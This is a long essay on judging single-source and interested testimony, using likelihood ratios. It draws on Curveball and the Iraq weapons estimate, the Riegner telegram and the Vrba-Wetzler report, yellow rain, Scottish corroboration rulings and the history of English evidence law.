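The October 2002 estimate attributed its judgement on mobile factories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, three sources had provided one report each. A second asylum seeker said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological weapons, but he retracted this in October 2003. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, introduced a man who said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The last source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

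The estimate should not have included information from the exile group's source. The CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator shortly after Defense HUMINT first questioned him in February 2002, and Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice in May. But it never recalled his report or attached the notice to it, so an analyst who opened the report had to remember the notice. By July analysts were using the report again. Its information went into the estimate and then into the speech that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, gave to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the draft speech but did not realise that the information came from that source.

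The phrase "multiple sources" was therefore accurate but badly misleading. A reader who assumed four witnesses of similar weight would have multiplied four likelihood ratios, even though nearly all the evidence came from one man. With the numbers used earlier, that reader would have reached a probability of 98%, when the evidence supported one not far above 50%.

The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". According to the commission, the analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have assumed that somebody had vetted him. The estimate did not mention that American services had no direct access to him, or that the Germans had reported early in 2001 that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.

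At a meeting in 2001, all the allied intelligence services present judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable. Their agreement seemed to add support, but they were all assessing one man's reports, so it amounted to several opinions about a single piece of evidence.

### The wall

In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that pictures of a site contradicted Curveball's description, showing a wall across the path he said the trailers used. The analysts set this aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. When pictures of another site did not show the mobile equipment the second asylum seeker had reported there, the analysts assumed Iraq was hiding it from satellites. In a memorandum, the CIA told a senior policymaker that UN inspectors had searched for the mobile units for years without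 finding any, and that this indicated the units were "well hidden".

This was more reasonable than it sounds. After the Gulf War, the agencies had learned that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and Iraq did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. If a country is good at hiding things, many searches will fail, so a failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

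A failed search is still evidence that the factories did not exist. Suppose a search would find real factories only 30% of the time. It would then fail 70% of the time if the factories existed and every time if they did not, so a failure multiplies the odds by 0.7 and lowers a probability of 50% to 41%. Five independent failures would lower it from 50% to 14%. If the same trick defeated all five searches, they would not be independent, and the probability would fall by less. However good Iraq was at hiding factories, a failed search could not make them more likely to exist.

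### The analysts' case for Curveball

On 19 December 2002 the two sides argued about Curveball at CIA headquarters. Margaret Henoch, whose group dealt with the German service, said that nobody had properly vetted him and that the agencies should not rely on him. An analyst from the CIA's weapons centre defended him just as strongly.

The next day, the executive assistant who had called the meeting wrote down the case for Curveball. Curveball's reports were detailed and technical, and technical intelligence confirmed that facilities he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". American contractors had replicated the design Curveball described, and it worked. Another émigré had reported that Iraq filled munitions with biological agent from a mobile facility south of Baghdad.

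These were serious reasons. In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, but the service was still inclined to believe a significant part of what he reported because of the technical detail.

Most of this evidence showed that mobile factories were possible and that Iraq had at least thought about them. It was much weaker evidence that Curveball had seen one. The inspectors would have found the same documents whether he had seen a factory or made it up. A man who had merely been to a building could say where it was, and a liar who knew some chemical engineering would describe equipment that would work.

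Henoch made some of these points at the meeting. She argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a location, and that he could have got some of his knowledge from published material. In January 1999, ten months before he reached Germany, UN inspectors had reported that Iraq once considered mobile plants.

Evidence about the man himself finally discredited him. After the invasion, CIA analysts interviewed his former supervisors in Baghdad and learned that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said it began the secret programme. The people he had named as participants denied knowing about it, and its supposed designers had never heard of him. He had said the accident killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was out of the country at the time. When CIA officers at last questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the six-foot-high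 wall.

The agencies could hardly have interviewed Curveball's old supervisors before the war, but they could have asked him about the wall. The commission thought that the CIA's leaders should have pushed the Germans harder for access to him, even if that strained relations between the services.

Curveball also had something to gain, and the CIA later suggested that he had lied to win permanent asylum. Henoch had written before the war that he was more helpful when he needed help with resettlement, and she told the December meeting that his reporting had declined after he received the equivalent of a green card. The decline alone does not prove that he lied, because he may have run out of things to report, but it was another reason to find out who he was. The CIA's investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had told him what to say.

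For a while after the invasion, Curveball seemed to have been right. Coalition forces found two odd trailers in the spring of 2003. Curveball looked at photographs of them and picked out parts that he said resembled the equipment he had described. In May the CIA presented the trailers as evidence of a hidden biological weapons programme. They appeared to confirm Curveball's account, but they had been identified partly on his word. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

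### How the doubts failed to reach Powell

Powell and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from his speech. But on 5 February 2003 he still told the Security Council that an eyewitness's account of the mobile factories "has been corroborated by other sources".

Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, says a German intelligence representative told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny this if asked. Prados notes that, according to Tenet's memoirs, the German later denied having called Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Even that milder warning is hard to reconcile with what Powell told the Council.

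Drumheller passed the remark on but thought it was "no big deal". He assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, also told the commission he did not recall knowing at the time how central Curveball was. So some of the people who knew about the doubts were relying on corroboration that did not exist. The executive assistant who had called the December meeting knew how much depended on Curveball, but he regarded the weapons analyst as the "master" of the case, and his summary of the meeting played down Henoch's objections.

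The next warning came in writing on 27 January 2003, when the CIA's station in Germany reported that the German service had been unable to verify Curveball's information and called the source "problematical". Drumheller says he then told John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember any such meeting, and Tenet says he and Drumheller spoke that night, but not about Curveball.

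All three men had reputations to protect by the time they gave these accounts, so the messages written before the speech are better evidence. They show that several people at the CIA knew of the doubts. The commission was confident that some version of these doubts had reached McLaughlin, but found that the criticism seemed to become less pointed as people wrote it down and passed it up the chain of command. It found no evidence that anyone had told Powell.

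### The 45-minute claim

The British government made a similar mistake with a report that had passed through several people. Its September 2002 dossier on Iraq said that Iraqi forces could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Salon (2004) reported that the claim's position in the dossier allowed people to think it meant missiles that could hit Israel or Cyprus. The claim referred only to battlefield weapons, for which 45 minutes would be unremarkable.

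In July 2004, a review of the intelligence led by Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, found that one link in the chain of sources behind the 45-minute claim had come into doubt. Butler said afterwards that the information behind the claim was third-hand. *Butler Report*, a parliamentary exchange between Jones and Straw, dates these concerns to May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

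An official could describe either three independent witnesses or a chain of three people relaying a claim as "three sources". Each extra independent witness makes the claim more probable, whereas each extra person in a chain adds another chance of error. If three people each pass on a message correctly nine times in ten, it arrives intact only 73% of the time.

The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, quotes Butler's finding that two sources supplied about two-thirds of the intelligence reports circulated in 2002. One reported accurately on some important matters, but on stocks of chemical and biological weapons he could only repeat what his contacts in Baghdad told him. The other had a good record with the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, but was quoting a new informant who had links to Iraqi opposition groups. Although a good record shows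 that a source reports accurately what he knows, it does not show that the people he quotes are telling the truth.

In his press statement, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), Butler partly blamed these long chains, which he called the "Chinese whispers" problem. He also thought that SIS had relied too much on untried agents and not checked its sources well enough. The first check on the review's list, as printed in The Independent, is whether everyone along the chain has quoted the informant properly.

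The government's experts might have caught some of the problems. Brian Jones, an intelligence analyst at the Ministry of Defence, and his staff objected to parts of the dossier before publication. Their superiors overruled them, relying on a report the experts were not allowed to see. Butler found that their concerns were justified and that they should have seen the report.

The dossier also claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories. Britain's main source for this, whose reports came through an allied service, was apparently Curveball. British and American officials who were reassured by each other's conclusions about the laboratories were therefore probably relying on the same man. Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the review had found the source's reporting "seriously flawed". According to Butler, the plant the source described could not have produced stocks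 of biological agent in any case.

### Laws that require a second witness

Some legal systems do not allow a conviction on one person's word, however convincing it is. The US Constitution allows a conviction for treason only "on the Testimony of two Witnesses to the same overt Act", or if the accused confesses in open court. Two people who each saw a different act of treason are not enough. This caution is justified because the government that brings a charge of treason also claims to be the victim, and English kings had used the charge against their opponents.

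Scotland applies a similar rule to crime in general. In *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023), seven judges of the High Court of Justiciary, Scotland's highest criminal court, traced the rule to biblical, Roman and canon law and observed that it mattered especially when the penalty was death. A second witness who did not see the crime can corroborate the first by testifying to physical evidence or other circumstances. The judge counts the sources before anyone considers how good they are, and if there are fewer than two, the prosecution fails.

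The argument for such a rule is that juries cannot reliably tell a good liar from an honest witness. A fixed rule protects the accused even when a false accuser is convincing. It also gives the police a reason to keep investigating after the first statement.

The objection is that the rule considers the number of witnesses but not the strength of their evidence. Suppose one excellent witness has a likelihood ratio of 20, and two mediocre but independent witnesses have ratios of 3 each, or 9 together. The single witness provides much stronger evidence, but only the pair satisfies the rule. Two liars who have agreed on a story would also satisfy it, as would the October 2002 estimate, which had four sources.

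The rule can also protect people who commit crimes in private. In a rape case, the only direct evidence is usually the testimony of the complainer, the Scots law term for the person who says the crime happened to them. Under a 1997 decision, a friend who saw her in distress soon afterwards could corroborate that she had not consented, but not that penetration had taken place. The High Court of Justiciary overruled that decision in 2023, holding that her distress could corroborate her whole account of the rape, as could what she said at the time, at least if she was distressed when she said it.

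Nine judges went further in October 2024. In the leading opinion in *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM*, Carloway (2024) held that a prompt statement can corroborate the complainer's evidence even if she showed no distress, and can corroborate the attacker's identity as well as the crime. In one of the trials behind the ruling, a woman had told two passers-by at an Edinburgh bus stop that she had been raped. The trial judge told the jury that her distress was corroboration but her words were not.

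The court reasoned that the person who heard the statement is a separate witness from the person who made it. Defence lawyers in the 2023 case had objected that the words still came from the complainer, and that a complainer might in effect corroborate herself.

The passers-by can confirm that the woman said she had been raped, and that she said so before she had much time to invent a story or misremember, so her statement deserves some weight. But if a complainer was lying or had mistaken who attacked her, the person who heard her can only repeat the lie or mistake. Distress is better evidence that something terrible happened because it is harder to fake, but it does not identify the attacker.

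Carloway acknowledges that courts in other Commonwealth countries and Ireland do not treat a complainer's earlier statements as proof independent of her testimony, unless they were closely connected to the event. He thinks this is understandable where the law does not require corroboration. He also argues that the main protection against a wrongful conviction is that the jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and that rules forbidding jurors to use relevant evidence make it harder to reach a just verdict.

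One of the nine judges disagreed about identity, warning that the ruling would effectively remove the need to corroborate who committed the crime, according to Scottish Legal News' *Sexual offences*. The Law Society of Scotland's *Solicitors concerned at court's ruling on corroboration* (2024) predicted far-reaching consequences. If these predictions are right, more Scottish verdicts will depend on how much the jury believes one person, as verdicts already do in most of Europe and the Commonwealth.

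## True accounts that were not believed

Requiring a second witness also delays help when the first witness is right. In August 1942 American and British officials received a report of a plan to murder the Jews of German-occupied Europe. The central claim was true, and the killing had already begun. But the report had passed through four people, the officials did not know its original source, and it came from an organisation that wanted them to act, so it was poor evidence by the tests that discredit Nayirah's and Curveball's stories.

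### The Riegner telegram

The report started with Eduard Schulte, the German director of a mining firm. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had dined at one of the firm's villas in July after touring Auschwitz. Schulte, who secretly opposed the Nazis, learned of the visit and the plan, and travelled to Switzerland. He told a Jewish banker, who told an official of the Swiss Jewish communities, who told Gerhart Riegner, the representative of the World Jewish Congress in Geneva. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Riegner Telegram*, Riegner kept Schulte's name secret, and historians did not confirm his role until 1983.

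On 8 August Riegner asked the American consulate in Geneva to pass a message to Rabbi Stephen Wise, the president of the Congress. He gave the British a similar message for Sydney Silverman, a member of Parliament. Riegner wrote that Hitler's headquarters was considering a plan to deport between 3.5 and 4 million Jews to the east and kill them "at one blow" that autumn, possibly with prussic acid. He described the informant as generally reliable but warned that he could not confirm the report.

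The American vice-consul thought the report credible, but his superior in Bern, Leland Harrison, wrote that it had the "earmarks of war rumor inspired by fear". Harrison's note is attached to DocsTeach's *Telegram to Secretary of State from American Legation at Bern, Switzerland* (1942). He accepted that Jews were dying, but blamed ill-treatment, hunger and disease.

In Washington, the State Department decided not to pass Riegner's message to Wise. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Undelivered Telegram from Gerhart Riegner to Rabbi Stephen Wise* reproduces a draft covering letter by Paul Culbertson, an official at the department. Culbertson disliked sending the message but feared that Wise "might put up a kick" if he found out about it later. In the letter, he described the message as one of many unreliable war rumours. His supervisor crossed the letter out and wrote "Do not send".

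The Foreign Office in London also hesitated, but it gave Silverman his copy. He forwarded it to Wise, who received it three weeks after Riegner's visit to the consulate. Wise took it to Sumner Welles, the undersecretary of state, who asked him to keep it from the press while the department investigated. Welles consulted American diplomats in Switzerland, the Red Cross and the Vatican. Riegner kept sending reports, and in November four sworn statements arrived through Harrison, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Riegner Report*. On 24 November Welles told Wise that the evidence confirmed his deepest fears.

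The officials had some reason for doubt. Besides being fourth-hand, the message was wrong about the timing, because the SS had been gassing Jews at Chelmno in Poland since December 1941. Jewish leaders were sceptical too, so prejudice against Jews cannot explain all of the disbelief. When Richard Lichtheim, who represented the Zionist movement in Geneva, sent a similar report to Jerusalem that August, an official there replied that one had to distinguish reality from "imagination aggravated by justified fear".

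But the prior probability was much higher than Harrison suggested in his note. Hitler had publicly threatened the annihilation of Europe's Jews in 1939, and in September 1941 British intelligence had told Winston Churchill that German police were killing all the Jews they caught. In his reply to Jerusalem, now in the Jewish Virtual Library's collection of his letters, Lichtheim combined the evidence of the deportations from Warsaw, the murder of Latvia's Jews, and a second, highly placed source unconnected with the first.

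Combining independent reports can persuade even a very suspicious listener. Suppose an official gives the plan a prior probability of 10% and thinks each source would report it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. One report raises the probability to 25%, and three independent reports raise it to 75%. An official who dismisses each report because it is unconvincing alone will still put the probability at 10% after the third.

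The State Department was entitled to doubt Riegner. Its worse mistake was to withhold the message because it was unconfirmed. Delivering it would have had almost no downside, and Wise could have helped to check it. Germany murdered more than a million Jews between late July and early November 1942. Earlier belief might not have saved many of them, since the Allied armies were far from the killing sites.

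A Foreign Office official who met Silverman on 26 November reasoned better. In his minute (The National Archives, *Request for action in response to the rumours of the plan*), he wrote that Britain had no new evidence and that a public declaration would probably do little good. He still wanted the department to consider one urgently, because Britain would be in an appalling position if the stories proved true and it had done nothing. He also feared that Silverman and his friends would cause trouble. On 17 December the Allies condemned the extermination and promised to punish those responsible, but did not promise rescue.

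### The Vrba–Wetzler report

Much better evidence came out of Auschwitz in 1944. Rudolf Vrba and Alfréd Wetzler, two Slovak Jews who had worked as clerks in the camp, escaped on 10 April and reached Slovakia on foot. Vrba had also worked on the ramp where the trains arrived and had memorised details of the transports.

In Žilina, officials of the Slovak Jewish Council questioned the two men in separate rooms and compared their answers with the Council's records of the trains that had left Slovakia. Separate questioning made it harder for the men to improvise the same lie. They could still have agreed on a story during the escape, but they could not have made it match records they had never seen. The records were also two years old and, like the burial register in Kuwait, predated any dispute.

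The records could confirm that the men had been in Auschwitz and remembered who arrived, but not what happened to the people the SS led away from the ramp. Other escapees gave better support for that part. A Polish prisoner who escaped in November 1943 had separately described the gassings, and two more Jewish prisoners reached Slovakia in June 1944 and described the murder of the Jews then arriving from Hungary.

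Vrba and Wetzler estimated that the SS had gassed 1,765,000 Jews at Auschwitz by April 1944, far more than the roughly one million who historians now think died there during the whole war. Jean-Claude Pressac, a French researcher quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Holocaust*, found that they described the gassing correctly for one type of crematorium but wrongly assumed that the other type worked the same way. He thought the discrepancies confirmed that the report was authentic. Errors don't usually make a report more credible, but these are the kind to expect from prisoners who had to rely partly on what other prisoners told them.

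The men finished the report on 27 April. Jewish leaders in Budapest had a copy within weeks, possibly within days, but did not publish it. On 15 May Hungary began deporting its Jews, and by 9 July it had deported about 437,000, most of them to Auschwitz, where the SS killed the majority on arrival. The report did not reach Switzerland until June. The Czechoslovak representative in Geneva then gave a summary to the British legation, which telegraphed it to London. Hungary had deported most of the 437,000 before any Allied government read it, so slow transmission probably led to more deaths than disbelief in London or Washington did.

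For the rest of his life, Vrba blamed the leaders in Budapest. He believed that many people would have refused to board the trains if they had known where they were going. The historian Yehuda Bauer replied that many Hungarian Jews had already heard of the killings but could not bring themselves to believe what they had heard. If Bauer was right, publishing the report in May would have saved fewer people than Vrba hoped.

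After the BBC and the Swiss press covered the story, the Pope, President Roosevelt and the king of Sweden appealed to Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, who stopped the deportations in early July. About 200,000 Jews were still in Budapest. The report clearly contributed to that decision, but Horthy had other reasons. American aircraft had just bombed Budapest, the Soviet army was approaching, and he feared a coup.

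Some readers stayed hostile. Mosaic's *The Two Jews Who Escaped Auschwitz to Warn the World* (2022) quotes Foreign Office officials who complained of the "usual Jewish exaggeration". It also reports that the US Army magazine *Yank* declined to use the material in a feature on war crimes and asked for "a less Jewish account".

### The atrocity stories of the First World War

Other sceptics remembered the previous war. In May 1915 a British committee under Viscount Bryce, a respected former ambassador to Washington, published a report on German crimes in Belgium. It rested largely on about 1,200 depositions, mostly from refugees. The witnesses were not under oath, the committee withheld their names, and its members questioned none of them in person. The appendix included accounts of rapes and mutilations for which nobody has found other evidence.

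Much of the rest was true. *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda* (1914-1918-online, 2014) summarises work by the historians Horne and Kramer, who confirmed that more than 5,000 civilians died and 129 towns were partly or totally destroyed between August and October 1914. Other historians question how many of those deaths were crimes. The real killings made the invented ones easier to believe. When a rumour spread in 1917 that Germany was boiling down corpses to make soap, the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, saw no reason to doubt it given what the Germans had already done.

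In 1925 the British government conceded that the corpse story was unfounded. Ponsonby (1928), in *Falsehood in War-Time*, collected many more such stories and called falsehood "a recognized and extremely useful weapon in warfare". Many readers concluded that the whole account of German atrocities in Belgium had been propaganda.

The historian Walter Laqueur, whose argument The Jewish Press (2022) summarises, thought that these memories made people in Britain and America slow to believe the news from Poland. The best direct evidence is from August 1943, when the Allies were preparing a declaration on German crimes. The draft, which survives in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Standley)*, included a statement that the Germans were killing people in gas chambers. Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee,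 objected to it. He accepted that Germany was killing Jews, but he doubted the gas chambers because they reminded him of the corpse story, a lie which, he wrote, had caused people to dismiss true reports as propaganda. At Britain's request, the two governments removed the statement.

His colleague Roger Allen gave different reasons, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Great Britain & the Holocaust*. Allen could not see what advantage a gas chamber had over a machine gun, and he noted that the reports were vague and tended to come from Jewish sources. Jews wanted the Allies to act, but they were also the people the Germans were killing, so setting aside Jewish sources meant setting aside most of the surviving witnesses.

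So the effect was real for at least one powerful official, and Laqueur makes a good case that others shared it. Nobody can say how large it was. In January 1943, Gallup asked Americans about reports that Germany had killed two million Jews. 47% thought the reports were true and 29% thought they were just a rumour, but the poll did not establish why. Prejudice, secrecy and the scale of the crime would all have produced disbelief without Bryce. New falsehoods did not help. When Wise announced the extermination plan in November 1942, he added a false claim that people over 40 had heard before, that the Germans were making soap and fertiliser from corpses.

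### A defector who was right

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a biological institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He said his institute belonged to Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network secretly developing biological weapons, including strains of plague that resisted antibiotics. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons. By his account the programme was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected.

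Like Curveball, Pasechnik was a lone scientist who needed a new country and described secret germ weapons in convincing technical detail. But British specialists could question Pasechnik themselves, at length, about an institute he had demonstrably run. They also had an earlier reason to be suspicious of the Soviet Union, because in 1979 anthrax had killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and the Soviet government had blamed tainted meat.

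Britain and the United States privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which let their inspectors visit four sites, including Pasechnik's institute, in January 1991. Soviet officials denied everything, but the inspectors saw equipment that made little sense for medical research, such as a chamber for testing explosions. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. That year Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

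Alibekov also needed a new country to take him in, so his word alone would not have settled the matter. Yeltsin's admission is harder to discount, though he could blame the programme on his predecessors. Physical evidence also supported the older suspicion. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, mapped where the victims at Sverdlovsk had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Meselson had earlier considered the tainted-meat explanation plausible but changed his mind once he could investigate on site.

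### Yellow rain

Meselson was also the leading critic of another accusation about Soviet weapons. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons for use against resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them Hmong from the highlands of Laos, had described aircraft releasing a sticky yellow liquid, after which people bled, vomited and died. The US government put the deaths at more than 10,000.

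The physical evidence behind Haig's first announcement was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found the poisons. The same laboratory later reported them in other samples, but US Army and British government laboratories tested many more samples and did not find the poisons. The poisons also occur naturally in mouldy grain, so traces in a victim's blood might have come from food.

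The yellow spots contained a lot of pollen. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, worked on samples with Meselson and found that the pollen came from plants native to South-East Asia. Many of the grains were empty, as they are after a bee has digested them. Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in large numbers to defecate in flight. They were caught in a shower of bee droppings in Thailand in 1984. Defenders of the accusation suggested that the attackers had mixed pollen into the poison to help it spread, but this did not explain why they would have used digested pollen.

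Critics also objected to the interviews. American officials looked for refugees who said they knew of attacks, sometimes asked leading questions, and did not always separate what people saw from what they had heard. The officials seldom questioned others from the same villages who might have seen nothing. An American team that worked in Thailand from 1983 interviewed some of the witnesses again and got different accounts.

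If bees regularly leave yellow spots, refugees will report them whether or not anyone has used poison, so the spots have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even a thousand honest reports of them would add almost nothing to the case for a chemical attack. The reports of illness need a different explanation. Lao and Vietnamese forces were attacking Hmong villages, and many people died. The survivors may have linked real deaths to harmless droppings, much as doctors in Kuwait linked real burials to a rumour about incubators. But bee droppings would not rule out the use of some other chemical. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and many Hmong still say they were gassed.

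### What the cases can teach

The table sorts the claims by whether they were true and whether governments or other recipients acted on them.

| | Acted on | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Pasechnik's account; the Vrba–Wetzler report from June 1944 | The Riegner telegram until late 1942; the Vrba–Wetzler report in Budapest in May 1944 |
| **False** | Nayirah's story; Curveball's mobile factories | Manucher Ghorbanifar's warnings in 1984 |

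Yellow rain cannot be classified with certainty, although the claim about fungal poisons probably belongs with the false claims that governments acted on. The Bryce Report belongs with both the true accounts and the false claims, because it described real mass killings but many of the mutilations it reported never happened.

Ghorbanifar was an Iranian arms dealer who told the CIA about a plot to assassinate American presidential candidates. He failed lie-detector tests, and in July 1984 the agency warned other departments that he was a fabricator. Intelligence services presumably reject many such stories, and hardly any become known. Ghorbanifar is remembered only because the White House later used him as a middleman in secret arms sales to Iran.

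False stories that lead to disaster attract commissions, journalists and historians. Suppose governments act on 100 single-source warnings, of which 80 are true and 20 false, and that half of the false ones become famous but only one in 20 of the true ones. A well-read citizen will know of 14 cases, ten of them false. To that citizen, acting on one source will seem to go wrong 71% of the time, when the real rate is 20%.

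Successful action can also leave no evidence that it was needed. If a government heeds a warning and the plotters give up, the warning looks like a false alarm. True warnings that everyone ignored can also go unconfirmed. Historians know how accurate Riegner's central claim was because Germany lost the war, and the victors captured its files and found survivors.

The outcome of a case is also a poor guide to the quality of the decision. An official who clears a station whenever the chance of a bomb is 10% will find nothing nine times in ten, and may still be right to clear it every time. In a 1988 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to students, who rated the same decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases. Knowing the outcome also makes the right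 clue look obvious. Riegner's telegram now stands out from the other rumours, some of them false, that the same officials received in 1942.

It is fairer to judge the officials by what they knew, what they could easily have found out, and how much harm each mistake would have done. The vice-consul in Geneva passed on Riegner's message with the comment that it might well contain some truth, which would have been sensible even if the message had been a rumour.

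Famous cases can show how mistakes happen, such as when an official counts one source several times or judges each report alone, but not how often single-source warnings are true. To measure that, a researcher would need every warning an agency received over some period, or a random sample of them, including those it threw away. The agency would have to record at the time who the source was, what the source stood to gain, how probable the claim seemed and what the agency did about it. Later, people who did not know whether the agency had acted would have to establish which claims were true, and mark as unresolved any danger that the agency's action might have prevented. Most of the records are secret, and many agencies probably never wrote down a probability.

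## What an interest in the outcome does to evidence

Almost every source in these cases had an interest in being believed. Pasechnik needed a new country as much as Curveball did, and the World Jewish Congress wanted Allied action as much as Kuwait's exiled government wanted foreign intervention. Knowing that a source has an interest is therefore not enough to tell whether its report is true. An interest does make a misleading report more likely, and can do so in three ways.

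The source may invent facts, as Curveball did. It may practise selective disclosure, reporting the true facts that help its case and withholding the others. Groups linked to the Kuwaiti government did this with other people's testimony when they told health workers to keep quiet unless they would support the incubator story. Or the source may describe true facts in words that lead the audience to a false conclusion. The 45-minute claim in the British dossier would have misled people this way even if the underlying intelligence had been sound, because it was about battlefield weapons but readers could think it was about missiles.

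A fact-checker can catch an invention because at least one sentence in it is false, but selective disclosure and slanted framing can mislead even when every sentence is true. They are also safer for the source, who can always say that nobody asked, and an honest person can do either without noticing. Among people with reputations to protect, they are probably much more common than invention.

### How a true statement can mislead

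Suppose a safe system passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 30% of the time. A manufacturer runs the test once and announces a pass. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so a buyer who thought the system was 50% likely to be safe should now think it is 75% likely.

Now suppose the manufacturer runs ten independent tests of this kind, announces one pass and doesn't mention the other results. A safe system is practically certain to pass at least once in ten attempts, but a dangerous system will also pass at least once 97.2% of the time, because it fails all ten only 2.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 100/97.2, or about 1.03, so the announcement should raise the buyer's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to about 51%.

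The announcement is true, and its wording is the same in both cases. The other nine results could have been almost anything. Nine passes and one failure would favour safety by about 2,800 to 1, while three passes and seven failures would favour danger by about 30,000 to 1. Even three tests are enough to spoil the evidence, since the ratio has already fallen to 1.5.

The buyer usually does not know how many tests the manufacturer ran. If he thinks it equally likely that the manufacturer ran one test and would have published either result, or ran ten and chose a pass to publish, the ratio is again about 1.5. A manufacturer that ran only one test gets much less credit than it deserves, because buyers cannot tell it from one that ran ten. It would therefore benefit from having someone else count the tests. Nobody can calculate how common such selection is, but researchers have tried to measure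 it in company-funded studies.

### When an interest is a reason to set evidence aside

People often dismiss interested sources altogether. Written out in full, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The source gains if the audience believes the claim.
2. A source that gains from being believed is more likely to make the claim when it is false.
3. The source would therefore make the claim about as often if it were false as if it were true.
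4. A report that is equally likely either way is no evidence.
5. The audience should therefore set the report aside.

An interest in the outcome can make a witness more likely to report something false. The mistake is usually to conclude that he would make the report about as often whether or not it was true. If a witness reports real events 90% of the time, and a reason to want the audience convinced raises his false-report rate from 5% to 30%, his report still triples the odds that his claim is true. Setting it aside would be right only if his false-report rate rose to about 90%.

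An interest in the outcome sometimes makes a source's claim worthless as evidence. A salesman on commission will call a car reliable whether it is or not, so his saying so is no reason to believe it. How much an interest weakens another source's claim depends on how much the source stands to gain, how easily somebody could expose a false claim, and what would happen to the source then.

It is a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because its source has an interest in it. A car salesman's praise leaves the probability that the car is good where it was before he spoke, and plenty of salesmen sell good cars. It is also a fallacy to discount evidence that does not depend on the source's word. Anyone can check a lobbyist's calculation, and pointing to the lobbyist's employer does not show that it is wrong, though the employer is a good reason to ask what the lobbyist left out.

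Setting aside every interested source would also usually exclude the people who know most about an event, because they have a stake in it. The British officials who distrusted Jewish sources should have seen this. English courts nevertheless refused to hear interested witnesses for about two centuries.

### Why English courts changed their minds

In *Ferguson v. Georgia* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the history of rules against testimony from interested witnesses. By the end of the sixteenth century, English courts barred the parties to a civil case from testifying. In the seventeenth century they extended the ban to anyone else with an interest in the result, mainly because they thought such people untrustworthy. A Maine court later wrote that judges under this rule had "shuddered" at letting anyone with even a slight interest testify.

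Starkie's *Practical Treatise of the Law of Evidence* (3rd ed., 1842) explains that the ban on testimony from interested witnesses covered only a direct and certain legal interest. A man with a small legal claim on the outcome could not testify, while someone with a strong but uncertain hope of benefiting could. A witness could also sign away his claim and then testify, though his sympathies had presumably not changed. Starkie noticed that judges were uneasy with the rule and preferred, when they could, to treat an interest as a reason to believe a witness less.

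Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wanted to abolish the ban on testimony from interested witnesses. He argued in *The Rationale of Punishment* that the only good reason to reject a witness is that he is more likely to mislead the judges than to set them right. An interest in the outcome does not show that a witness is likely to mislead. Bentham wrote in *The Works, Volume VI* that "any motive may operate as a cause either of veracity or of mendacity." A merchant who hopes to keep his customers, for example, has a financial reason to tell them the truth.

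Bentham wanted lawyers to question interested witnesses, the law to punish them for lying, and the public to be able to watch, so that courts would not have to simply trust them. He also proposed written instructions to help judges weigh suspicious evidence, and a record of the cases in which courts had received it. According to a summary of Bentham in *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), a court should refuse evidence only when the delay and expense of getting it would probably outweigh its value.

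Parliament adopted this view in stages. The preamble to the 1843 Act, reproduced in vLex's *Evidence Act 1843*, states that the existing law often obstructed "the Inquiry after Truth" and that those deciding a case should judge the witnesses' credibility for themselves. The Act let interested witnesses testify but still barred the parties and their spouses. The *Evidence Act 1851* allowed parties to testify in civil cases and let the other side compel them to. Criminal defendants, who have the greatest interest in the outcome, were not allowed to testify until 1898.

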